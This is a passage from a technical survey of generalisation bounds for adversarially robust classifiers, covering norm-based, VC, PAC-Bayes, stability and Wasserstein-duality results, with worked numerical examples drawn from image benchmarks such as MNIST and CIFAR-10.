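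The other proposed cause, the attack itself, is a weaker explanation. It enters the bound through B+ε. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, B is 1 and ε is 0.031, so the attack raises this factor by about 3%, yet the same network's gap more than doubles, from 26.34 points on clean data to 58.90 under attack. The adversarial bound is also larger than the clean one by a factor of about h, but that factor comes from covering the weights and may not reflect a property of the networks themselves.

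The numbers themselves are far from any possible error rate. On CIFAR-10 the norm products run from about 10¹⁰ upwards, and Xiao and colleagues put the bounds above 10⁹. Since the bound falls as 1/√n, bringing 10⁹ down to 1 would take (10⁹)² = 10¹⁸ times as much data, or 5 × 10²² images in place of 50,000, even if the norms stayed the same. (They set each M_j to the trained layer's norm, which strictly requires a list of limits fixed in advance. The correction is negligible beside 10⁹.)

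This bound also has problems as a way to rank models, which a loose bound could still do. The plotted ratios of norm product to margin are around 10⁹ for VGG-11 and at least 10¹² for VGG-19, although the gaps of the two networks cover much the same range. Selecting by this bound would therefore nearly always favour the shallower network. Xiao and colleagues make no claim across architectures, noting that larger models naturally have larger norm products. Jiang and colleagues found that many norm-based measures ranked models in the wrong order.

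### What weight decay does to the terms

If large norms cause the gap, penalising them should shrink it. Xiao and colleagues found that adding weight decay to adversarial training lowered both the norm product and the robust generalisation gap of VGG-16 and VGG-19. They then raised the coefficient for VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009. The gap narrowed at first and was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error rose. They measured the margin as the 5th percentile over attacked training images. It was negative from 0.006 upwards, so at least 5% of those images were misclassified. At 0.009 the network learned nothing, and its training and test errors were both 90%.

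The lowest norm figure they report for adversarial training is 6.01 × 10¹², compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training. The adversarial figure came from a weight decay coefficient of 0.004, but they used 0.0005, an eighth of that, for most of their experiments because it gave the best robust accuracy. Some weight decay is useful in adversarial training, but these results do not support increasing it until the complexity term stops falling.

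Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that networks with small weights cannot fit attacked training images, so training increases the weights. They say confirming this would need larger experiments.

### When the lowest robust training error misleads

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, an older measure of a class that does not depend on norms, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension justifies choosing the member with the lowest training error, given enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this justification can fail under attack.

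Their construction starts with m inputs so far apart that their perturbation ranges do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels these inputs correctly. For each subset of the inputs, the class has one classifier with a weak point, where it gives the wrong label, within the perturbation range of each input in the subset. No two classifiers share a weak point. On clean data the class has a VC dimension of at most 1, because no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels. But an adversary can move an input to a weak point within its range, so under attack each classifier fails on exactly the inputs in its subset. Since every subset of the m inputs has such a classifier, the VC dimension of the worst-case losses is at least m.

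To see why this makes the learner fail, take 3m such inputs and keep only the classifiers with weak points near exactly m of them. Suppose the data is spread evenly over 2m of the inputs. The classifier whose weak points all lie near the other m is then perfectly robust. A learner that has seen m examples can avoid weak points near those, but it has no information about which other inputs the data covers. The data covers at least half of the unseen inputs, so on average at least m/2 of the chosen classifier's weak points lie near inputs the data covers. Its average robust error is therefore at least 25%, even though its robust training error is zero. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into one class that still has VC dimension at most 1 but that no amount of data makes learnable in this way.

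The failure affects every proper learning rule, meaning one that must output a member of the class. The standard example is choosing the member with the lowest robust training error, which adversarial training approximates. The VC dimension of the classifiers therefore cannot serve as a general-purpose penalty on worst-case risk in model selection, and the penalty has to measure the worst-case losses instead.

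The example is artificial, and familiar classes can behave better. Yin and colleagues cite a proof that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not grow under attack. Norm limits also give a guarantee for every member of a class. The 2026 bound for deep networks is one such guarantee, but it requires impossibly large samples.

### Voting among robust classifiers

Montasser and colleagues also proved that any class with finite VC dimension V is robustly learnable if the learner may output a predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote of its members. Their method could need a number of examples exponential in V.

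*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that bagging removes that exponential dependence. The learner draws many random samples from the training set, with repeats allowed, and for each sample finds a classifier with the lowest robust training error. These classifiers then vote on each prediction. If some member of the class has zero robust error, the robust error of the vote is of order (V + log(1/δ))/n.

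Voting helps because the adversary must choose one perturbed input. Each classifier may have a weak point near the same image, but the vote fails only if a single perturbation fools at least half of them. In the construction above, the classifiers have different weak points, so such a perturbation is hard to find. Montasser proves that, for a typical example, any one perturbation fools only a small fraction of the classifiers that training on different samples would produce.

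Ordinary learning needs only three training runs, whereas the number needed for robust learning depends on the dual VC dimension V*. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of labels is produced by some input. V* equals the VC dimension V for linear classifiers but can reach 2^(V+1) − 1. On the order of V* runs are enough, and for some classes a learner allowed only V* − 1 runs has a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however much data it has.

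Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, followed in September with a different vote and a short proof. They keep each training example with probability one half, train a classifier on the examples kept, and combine the classifiers from all such subsets. Suppose there are q examples for which leaving out any one makes the vote fail on that example. A classifier trained on an example is correct on all its perturbations, so it can fail only on examples missing from its subset. A particular pattern with at least q/5 failures therefore requires at least q/5 particular examples to be missing, which has probability at most 2^(−q/5). When q is large, a finite VC dimension allows too few patterns to make up for such small probabilities, and they conclude that q is at most 60V.

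Their rates also cover the case in which no model in the class is perfectly robust, and they match the best possible rates for ordinary learning up to constants. In that sense robust learning needs no extra data, but the comparison is between the hardest distributions in each setting. On an easy distribution, robust learning can need much more data than ordinary learning. For example, Yin and colleagues cite a result of Schmidt and colleagues that separating two spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions takes a constant number of examples in ordinary learning and about √d in robust learning.

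These papers give an engineer a new candidate to consider, a vote of adversarially trained networks, but no usable numerical guarantee. When V/n is above 1, as can easily happen with large networks, the guarantee is vacuous. The theorems also assume exact minimisers of the robust training error, whereas PGD training gives approximate ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such votes improve adversarial training in practice.

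### The law of robustness

Every complexity term so far rises with the size of the class, which seems to recommend small models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result that seems to recommend large ones. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a model, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A model with a small constant responds smoothly, so small attacks have little effect. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions to below the noise level, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

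$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting n examples of d values each takes roughly n parameters, but by this law, fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd. A model with 50,000 parameters that fits 50,000 images of 3,072 values each has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, and bringing that lower bound down to 1 takes about 150 million parameters.

The proof begins with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. If the data satisfy isoperimetry, as Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere do, a smooth function in high dimension is almost constant on most inputs, so it fits n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). The probability that a class of N such functions contains one that fits is at most N times this bound. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L². For a model with p parameters, log N is roughly p.

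Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters, assuming the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. They call the comparison highly speculative. It is weak support for the law because the assumed dimension spans a factor of ten and the experiments measured robust test accuracy, not smoothness. By similar reasoning, they estimate that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters.

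Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law from squared error to Bregman divergence losses. Later work also showed that the law depends on assumptions about the data distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that on general distributions a number of parameters of order n may be enough. For arbitrary bounded data, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d). With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains the model.

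von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, carry the law over to classifiers, whose outputs jump and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They use class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy data with about n parameters must have low stability, and high stability again takes about nd.

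### Whether the two conflict

The law of robustness and the case for small classes rest on the same mathematics. von Berg and colleagues derive their law from a bound on Rademacher complexity whose main term, for a finite class of classifiers that all have stability of at least S, is proportional to

$$\frac1S\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and stands for the number of parameters. If this term is small, every classifier in the class has a training error close to its true error, so none can fit the noise. A stable classifier that does fit the noise can therefore exist only in a class where the term is large, which means one with many parameters.

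At equal stability, the smaller class still has the better bound. But quadrupling the number of parameters does not worsen the bound if it also doubles the stability. Choosing the smaller class is therefore sound advice about the complexity term when other factors are held fixed, but a larger model may change those factors. It may also lower the training term, which a comparison of complexity terms leaves out.

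Experiments by von Berg and colleagues partly support this exchange. They trained fully connected networks with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. Stability rose with width and followed test accuracy, while weight norms did not, but the rise in stability levelled off. Doubling the width of the hidden layers roughly quadruples most of the parameter count, so this bound also gets worse with width once stability no longer doubles each time the width does. They used ordinary training, so the experiments do not show how width affects the robust generalisation gap after adversarial training.

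If the law's assumptions hold, neither more data nor a different network size can make the 2026 bound for deep networks useful for a ReLU network that keeps fitting noisy labels. By the law, such a network has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p), and the product of its layer norms is at least as large. The bound multiplies this product by √p and divides it by √n, so n and p cancel, leaving at least about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. The estimate of 10¹⁸ times the data was optimistic because it held the norms fixed.

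Fitting noise smoothly is not a good goal. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that it creates a robust generalisation gap. Suppose the loss is squared error and the noise level is 0.04, so no model's true risk can be below 0.04. If a model's clean training error is 0.01 and an attack can change its output by at most 0.05, its empirical robust risk is at most (√0.01 + 0.05)² = 0.0225, and the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175. At the same training error, a smoother model has a lower empirical robust risk and, by this argument, a larger guaranteed gap.

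The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a large network may still not be robust. The VGG-19 above fits nearly every attacked training image yet fails on 58.92% of attacked test images. The law does not apply to a model whose training error stays above the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point to early stopping as a way around the law, but compressing a large network into a small one that fits the data equally well does not avoid it. An engineer who accepts some training error can therefore choose a smaller or more strongly regularised network without contradicting the law.

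## Complexity terms computed from the trained model

A bound over a whole class must hold for its worst member, which makes the complexity term very large for deep networks. Other complexity terms depend on the result of training, such as how far the weights moved from values chosen beforehand, how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, or how much a single example could have changed them. Some of these terms are small enough to give error bounds below 100%, but those bounds usually apply to a randomised version of the network.

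### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over weights. The engineer fixes one distribution, the prior P, without looking at the n training examples that the bound will use. After training, the engineer chooses another, the posterior Q, typically a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The classifier that the bound covers draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. (Despite the names, Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule.)

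The complexity term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)},$$

where q and p are the two densities. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that P made unlikely. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_n(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

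R(Q) and R_n(Q) are the risk and the empirical risk, averaged over weights drawn from Q. Raising b from the empirical risk until the two sides are equal gives an upper bound on the risk. A simpler but looser bound adds the square root of half the right-hand side to the empirical risk.

For one fixed network, the training error stays so close to the true error that the average of exp(n·kl) over random samples is at most 2√n. Because the engineer fixed P in advance, the same limit holds for networks drawn from P, and by Markov's inequality, their average is below 2√n/δ on all but a fraction δ of samples. The proof then moves from P to Q using the fact that, for any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. Setting g = n·kl gives the theorem, because kl is convex.

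The PAC-Bayes argument needs a loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the weights and one example. The worst loss within distance ε of an input meets both conditions, so Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023) could substitute it directly in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*. The adversary sees the weights drawn from Q before it acts. The value of ε affects the training term but does not appear in the divergence. The training term is now the hard part to compute, because it requires the true maximum loss around every training example, averaged over all the networks in Q.

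### A Gaussian example

Let P and Q be Gaussians with the same spread s in every direction, centred on w₀ and w. The terms for the spread cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|_2^2}{2s^2}.$$

Suppose training on 10,000 examples moves the weights a distance of 2 from w₀ = 0, and s is 0.1. The divergence is 4/0.02 = 200. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the theorem is (200 + 8.3)/10,000 = 0.0208. If networks drawn from Q misclassify 5% of the training examples, the upper bound on their error is 10.7%, or 15.2% with the looser version. The first row below shows this case, and the other two change the prior or the spread.

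| Centre of the prior | Spread s | Examples in the bound | Divergence | Training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 10,000 | 200 | 5% | 10.7% |
| Zero | 0.2 | 10,000 | 50 | 8% | 11.3% |
| Weights trained on 5,000 other examples | 0.1 | 5,000 | 12.5 | 5% | 7.2% |

Doubling the spread cuts the divergence to a quarter, but the extra noise raises the error, here by an assumed 3 points. A network that tolerates noise in its weights therefore gets a better bound, which is why researchers connect PAC-Bayes with flat minima, regions of weight space where the loss changes little. In the last row, half the data is used to train the prior, and the final weights are only 0.5 away from it. The bound improves even though n is halved, but the engineer could instead have used those examples as a test set.

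If an adversary raises the training error in the first row from 5% to 9%, the divergence stays at 200 and the bound rises from 10.7% to 16.0%.

### Back to a single network

Most deployed networks have fixed weights, so Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use the margin γ as a buffer to remove the randomness from the PAC-Bayesian guarantee. They count a training example as an error unless its margin stays above γ under every permitted perturbation. If random noise in the weights changes every such worst-case margin by less than γ/2, an example that the fixed network classifies with margin γ keeps a margin of at least γ/2 in the noisy network. The same reasoning in reverse transfers the noisy network's guarantee to the fixed one. The argument requires the noise to stay within this limit with probability at least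 one half.

It remains to find how much noise is harmless. An intermediate adversarial example, as in the Rademacher proof, shows that a change in the weights moves the worst-case margin by no more than it could move the ordinary margin at some input of length up to B + ε. Xiao, Sun and Luo then track the noise through the layers. For l layers of width at most h, they obtain

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_{n,\gamma}(f)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\Phi+\log(ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),\qquad \Phi=\prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

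The first term on the left is the robust error, and the second is the empirical robust risk with margin γ. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖₂ is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch an input. It can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm used in the Rademacher bound for deep networks. For example, a 500-by-500 matrix that preserves all lengths has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 22.

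The radius ε appears only in B + ε, and at ε = 0 the formula becomes the known bound for clean data. An earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse covered only specific attacks, required the loss gradient to stay above some κ at every input, and goes to infinity as κ approaches zero. Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the extra factors in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and do not explain why robust generalisation is poor. This supports the suspicion that the extra factor of h in the Rademacher bound comes from covering the weights. But for ℓ∞ attacks, a factor of √d remains.

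They also computed the bounds for VGG-19 networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: measured clean gap | 1.13 points | 9.21 points | 23.61 points |
| Ordinary training: bound on the gap | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Adversarial training: measured robust gap | 9.67 points | 51.41 points | 78.82 points |
| Adversarial training: bound on the gap | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

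A bound of 1 would correspond to 100 percentage points. The bounds rank the three datasets correctly but match the effect of adversarial training less well. On MNIST the gap grows 8.6-fold and the bound 2.4-fold, whereas on CIFAR-100 the gap grows 3.3-fold and the bound 49-fold.

The bound can be very large even when the norms are not. For a network with five length-preserving layers of 500 units each, B + ε and γ equal to 1, and 50,000 examples, the formula gives about 70, and the constant in the proof multiplies this by more than 100. The proof requires noise weak enough to be harmless in every network with the given norms, and such weak noise makes the divergence large. The bound is therefore still a worst case over those networks, even though it uses the trained weights.

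### Bounds below 100%

Keeping the randomness avoids that worst case, because one can measure how much the noise harms the network on the training sample. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did this for ordinary risk in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. By training Q to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, they got values below 100% for networks with millions of parameters and at most a tenth as many training examples.

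Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, applied this approach to attacked data, but with a weaker adversary. Their model is a vote of decision trees weighted by Q, so its predictions are deterministic. The theorem bounds the average error of single trees, and doubling this gives a bound for the vote. They attack each image by running PGD against the prior vote and then adding small random noise in 100 different ways. They bound the average error over such perturbations.

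For telling ones from sevens in MNIST, with perturbations of ℓ2 radius 1, the bound on the averaged error of a vote trained on these attacks is 6.5%. The measured averaged error on test images is 2.1%, and the error under ordinary PGD is 2.8%. Viallard and colleagues also bound the chance that at least one of the 100 perturbations succeeds. That bound is 13.7%, compared with a measured 2.5%.

An average over perturbations cannot exceed the maximum, so an upper bound on the average risk may not bound the worst-case risk. Viallard and colleagues prove that the two risks differ by at most a distance between the sampled perturbations and the worst ones, but computing that distance requires knowing the worst ones. They nevertheless describe their bounds as guarantees for the classical adversarial risk because the PGD error stays below them, which is only an observation about one attack on one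 test set. Their own results also give reason for caution, because without any defence the averaged error (26.3%) exceeds the PGD error (24.5%). Either PGD missed harmful perturbations or the added noise pushed some perturbations beyond the permitted radius.

The bound does rank their training methods in the same order as the error under PGD. It is 57.7% for no defence, 35.5% for uniform noise, 8.6% for a simpler iterated gradient attack and 6.5% for PGD, and the corresponding errors are 24.5%, 15.1%, 4.0% and 2.8%. These differences are large, so this is an easy test for a selection rule.

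Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, do cover the true maximum. They avoid searching for it by changing the classifier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most frequent prediction. If the winning class has probability p_A and every other class at most p_B, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees the same prediction for every input within the ℓ2 distance

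$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ is here the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. Mustafa and colleagues count a training example as an error unless the prediction is correct and this distance reaches the attack radius. The count can be too high but, apart from a sampling error that the theorem accounts for, not too low, which makes it safe to put into the PAC-Bayes bound where a PGD estimate would not be.

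They trained a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. The bounds are below 100% over a range of radii and, in their plots, only slightly above the certified error on test images. Certified error is an upper estimate of the true robust error, so the gap between the bounds and the true robust error may be larger.

On CIFAR-10, the prior used 70% of the training data, and with a prior that used no data the network did no better than guessing. Without the divergence in the training objective, the bounds became vacuous. Smoothing also limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, the bounds collapse from a radius of about 0.7, as expected, since the certified distance reaches only about 0.8 even if the network classifies all 10,000 noisy copies of an image the same way. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on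 eight A100 graphics processors.

The bound's tightness depends on a correction in the theorem. The calculation averages over only 300 networks drawn from Q, and the correction covers the resulting error. The main text divides the correction by the number of training examples, but the appendix divides it by the number of networks drawn, as the argument requires. At a training error of 30%, the appendix's valid version adds about 9 percentage points, while the main text's version adds about 1 with 15,000 training examples. Anyone relying on the plotted curves should check which version the published code uses.

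For linear regression, the worst-case loss under an ℓ2 attack has an exact formula, so computing it requires neither smoothing nor a search. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary move the features by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The worst move raises the prediction error from |y − ⟨w, x⟩| to |y − ⟨w, x⟩| + ε‖w‖₂. The paper uses the resulting loss to define a robust posterior, which gives more weight to predictors with low loss under attack. On seven real datasets at ε = 0.1, this posterior had a slightly lower loss under attack than the ordinary Bayesian posterior, for example 1.177 instead of 1.191 on California house prices.

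Their certificates bound the negative log-likelihood, which has no upper limit, so no fixed value marks a bound as vacuous. They tested the certificates on synthetic data with five features. One term in the certificates does not shrink with more data and depends on the length of the true parameter vector, which an engineer would not know. With their noise and prior settings, ε = 0.1, and features whose average squared length is 1, this term alone is about 7.6, while the true predictor's loss under attack would be about 0.5.

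| | Viallard and colleagues | Mustafa and colleagues | Sabanayagam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST, ones against sevens | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Synthetic, five features |
| Model | Vote of decision trees | Convolutional networks | Bayesian linear regression |
| Attack | Noisy copies of a PGD attack | Any ℓ2 change up to a radius | Any ℓ2 change up to a radius |
| Bound | 6.5% | Below 100%, plotted by radius | Log-likelihood loss, plotted by sample size |
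| Measured | 2.1% averaged, 2.8% under PGD | Certified test error slightly below the bound | Losses of 0.98 to 1.26 under attack, on the real datasets |
| Classifier or predictor covered | The deployed vote | Random weights and smoothed inputs | Random draw from the posterior |
| True worst perturbation covered | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these bounds is for a language model, and the largest network they cover has 41 million weights. The method for images also does not carry over directly to text, because an attacker on text replaces words, while the smoothing certificate covers small ℓ2 changes to a vector of numbers.

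### Weight norms and curvature during training

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which the robust error on test data rises late in training while the robust loss on training data keeps falling. It often begins soon after a cut in the learning rate, the size of the training steps. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang use PAC-Bayes to explain this. Their posterior describes how the weights scatter randomly under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates them using small random batches of examples.

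They start from a version of the bound in which the divergence enters linearly, divided by a constant τ. They then approximate the robust training loss near the trained weights by a quadratic function. If H is the matrix of its second derivatives and Σ the covariance of the scatter, the terms that matter most are

$$\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)+\frac{1}{2\tau\sigma_P^2}\big(\|w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\big)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\log\det\Sigma,$$

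where σ_P is the spread of the prior. The first term multiplies the variance in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The second penalises large weights. The last grows when the scatter contracts, because a narrow posterior is far from a broad prior.

A simple case shows how weights and curvature combine. Give the prior and the posterior the same spread s in all directions. The noise then costs s²Tr(H)/2 and the divergence ‖w‖²/(2τs²). More spread raises one and lowers the other, and at the best s their sum is

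$$\|w\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\tau}.$$

A weight-curvature index multiplies the size of the weights by the square root of the loss curvature. It can be computed for each layer and summed. Because the index depends on both factors, neither small weights nor low curvature alone is a good reason to select a model.

The account predicts two stages after a cut in the learning rate. First, smaller steps reduce the scatter along sharply curved directions, so the first term falls and robust accuracy jumps on both training and test data. Then the curvature grows as training continues, and eventually outweighs the reduction in scatter. For example, a direction with curvature 100 and variance 0.0001 contributes 0.005. If the cut reduces the variance tenfold, the contribution drops to 0.0005, and a tenfold rise in curvature brings it back to 0.005.

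Xu and Zhang estimated curvature and gradient noise at each epoch, and they report that the pattern fits this explanation. It suggests stopping before the curvature grows too large. The explanation is weaker as a guarantee, because the posterior is an approximation of SGD and the loss of a ReLU network lacks second derivatives at some points. Also, "worst-case" in the theorem means the exact maximum over perturbations, but they use PGD in place of that maximum when estimating H, so the measured curvature is that of the loss under PGD.

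### How much one training example matters

Stability bounds depend on how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. A training method is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one example changes the expected loss on any input by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most β. Suppose a fresh example replaces one of the training examples and the model is retrained. The expected losses on the fresh example before and after retraining differ by at most β. Because both examples come from the same distribution, the average of this difference is the expected generalisation gap.

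If SGD is run twice with the same random choices, on two samples of n examples that differ in only one example, most steps use an example that both samples contain. If the loss is smooth, meaning that nearby weights have nearby gradients, these steps change the weights in almost the same way in both runs. Only about one step in n uses the differing example and directly pushes the runs apart, so the effect of changing one example shrinks as n grows.

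The worst-case loss is not smooth, because the adversary can switch to a different perturbation after a tiny change in the weights. For example, if a model has one weight w, an input of 1, a target of 1 and ε = 0.1, its worst-case squared loss for positive w is (|w − 1| + 0.1w)². The slope of this loss is −0.18 just below w = 1 and 0.22 just above it, whereas the slope of the clean loss (w − 1)² passes through 0 there without a jump. Two training runs on either side of w = 1 therefore move in different directions even on an example they share, and this can happen at any step.

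Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, build on an earlier analysis of this effect. After T steps with a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, their bound on the gap is

$$\frac1n+\frac{2\varphi^2+n\varphi\eta}{\psi(n-1)}\,T.$$

Here φ limits the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, ψ limits how fast this slope changes, and η allows for jumps in it. For a smooth loss, η would be 0 and the bound would vanish as n grows. With jumps, the bound approaches φηT/ψ, which more data cannot reduce. This limit grows with the length of training, which matches the direction of robust overfitting.

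The bound's numerical values are too large to be informative, however. If the network's output and gradient each change by at most one unit per unit change in weight, the formula adds at least 4/3 for every training step. The term η contains a part that does not depend on ε, so it stays positive even when the adversary has no power. A deep network's true constants are also unknown, so the bound is useful only for comparing kinds of training.

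Zhang and colleagues make such a comparison in PRBench, a benchmark of 222 models on seven datasets with ten architectures. They compare adversarial training with methods that target probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. Averaging a smooth loss over random perturbations keeps it smooth, so by the argument above, simple methods that do this should generalise better than adversarial training. As expected, methods aimed at random perturbations consistently had smaller generalisation gaps, and they also had consistently higher clean accuracy.

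Adversarial training was nevertheless more versatile, improving robustness to both attacks and random perturbations across a range of settings. An engineer who chose the training method with the smallest gap could therefore end up with a less robust model. The theorem concerns the trained network's exact worst case, averaged over samples and training runs, while PRBench measures robustness with four attacks and random sampling.

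### Local robustness and ordinary risk

Some bounds use robustness as an ingredient but say nothing about attacks on new data. Their source is Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), which introduced algorithmic robustness. Divide the space of examples into K cells. Suppose that, whenever a training example and another point share a cell, the model's losses on them differ by at most ν. Then, for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

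$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+\nu+\sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A new example usually falls into a cell that contains training examples, where its loss is within ν of theirs. The square-root term accounts for the difference between each cell's share of the sample and its true probability. "Worst-case" refers to the point in a cell where the loss differs most from that of a training example. The left-hand side is the ordinary risk, which does not involve an adversary.

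Whether the bound is useful depends on the choice of cells. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 17 percentage points for 1,000 cells and 53 points for 10,000. Splitting the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels in two produces about 10²³⁶ cells. Using a few large cells keeps this term small, but the loss must then vary little across regions much wider than a typical attack radius, which low robust error at a small ε does not ensure.

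Later work makes the idea practical for large networks. Like the earlier work on gentle local robustness, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for networks exactly as trained, without added noise or compression. The guarantee therefore covers the deployed model, which removes the main drawback of the PAC-Bayes results. But it applies only to unperturbed data, and two networks with the same bound may have very different error rates under attack.

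## The cost of robustness and the choice of radius

For linear classifiers, the robustness term ε‖w‖₁/γ came from a formula for the worst perturbation. An adversary that can move the whole data distribution has many more options, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to a search around each example and one extra number, the transport penalty λ.

### Charging the adversary for moving data

The theorem rewrites the worst-case risk within Wasserstein radius ρ of a distribution D:

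$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(z)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\varphi_\lambda(z)\big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z',z)\big\}.$$

On the left, the adversary has a fixed budget. On the right, it may move each example z anywhere, but λ times the transport cost is subtracted from the resulting loss. The penalised loss φ_λ(z) is the largest value it can achieve from z after this subtraction.

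Every λ gives a valid upper bound. By the definition of φ_λ, the loss of an example after a move is at most φ_λ(z) plus λ times the cost of the move. The average cost is at most ρ, so the average loss is at most λρ plus the average of φ_λ. The harder part of the theorem is that, at the best λ, this bound equals the worst-case average loss.

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of examples wrong. Another 10% lie at distance 0.1 from the nearest input that it would misclassify, and the remaining 85% lie at distance 1. The loss counts mistakes, the cost is distance, and ρ is 0.005. The adversary can afford to move half of the nearby examples, since 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the worst-case error is 10%. The right-hand side gives these values:

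| Price λ | λρ | Average penalised loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 14% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 15% |

When λ, the penalty per unit of transport, is low, the adversary can move examples with little penalty, so the average penalised loss is high. When λ is high, the adversary moves nothing, but λρ is large. The best λ is 10 because the adversary causes ten mistakes per unit of transport. With ρ = 0.05, the adversary can move all the nearby examples and 4% of the data from the distant group, which gives an error of 19%. Each of the last mistakes takes one unit of transport, so the best λ drops to 1.

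An adversary that can move each input by at most 0.005 could cause no new mistakes here, and the robust error would stay at 5%. The same number therefore means quite different things as a perturbation radius and as a Wasserstein radius.

### A certificate from the training data

Sinha and colleagues turned this identity into a bound by averaging φ_λ over the n training examples and adding a complexity term Cₙ. With high probability, for all weights, radii and prices at once,

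$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(z)\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\lambda(z_i)+C_n.$$

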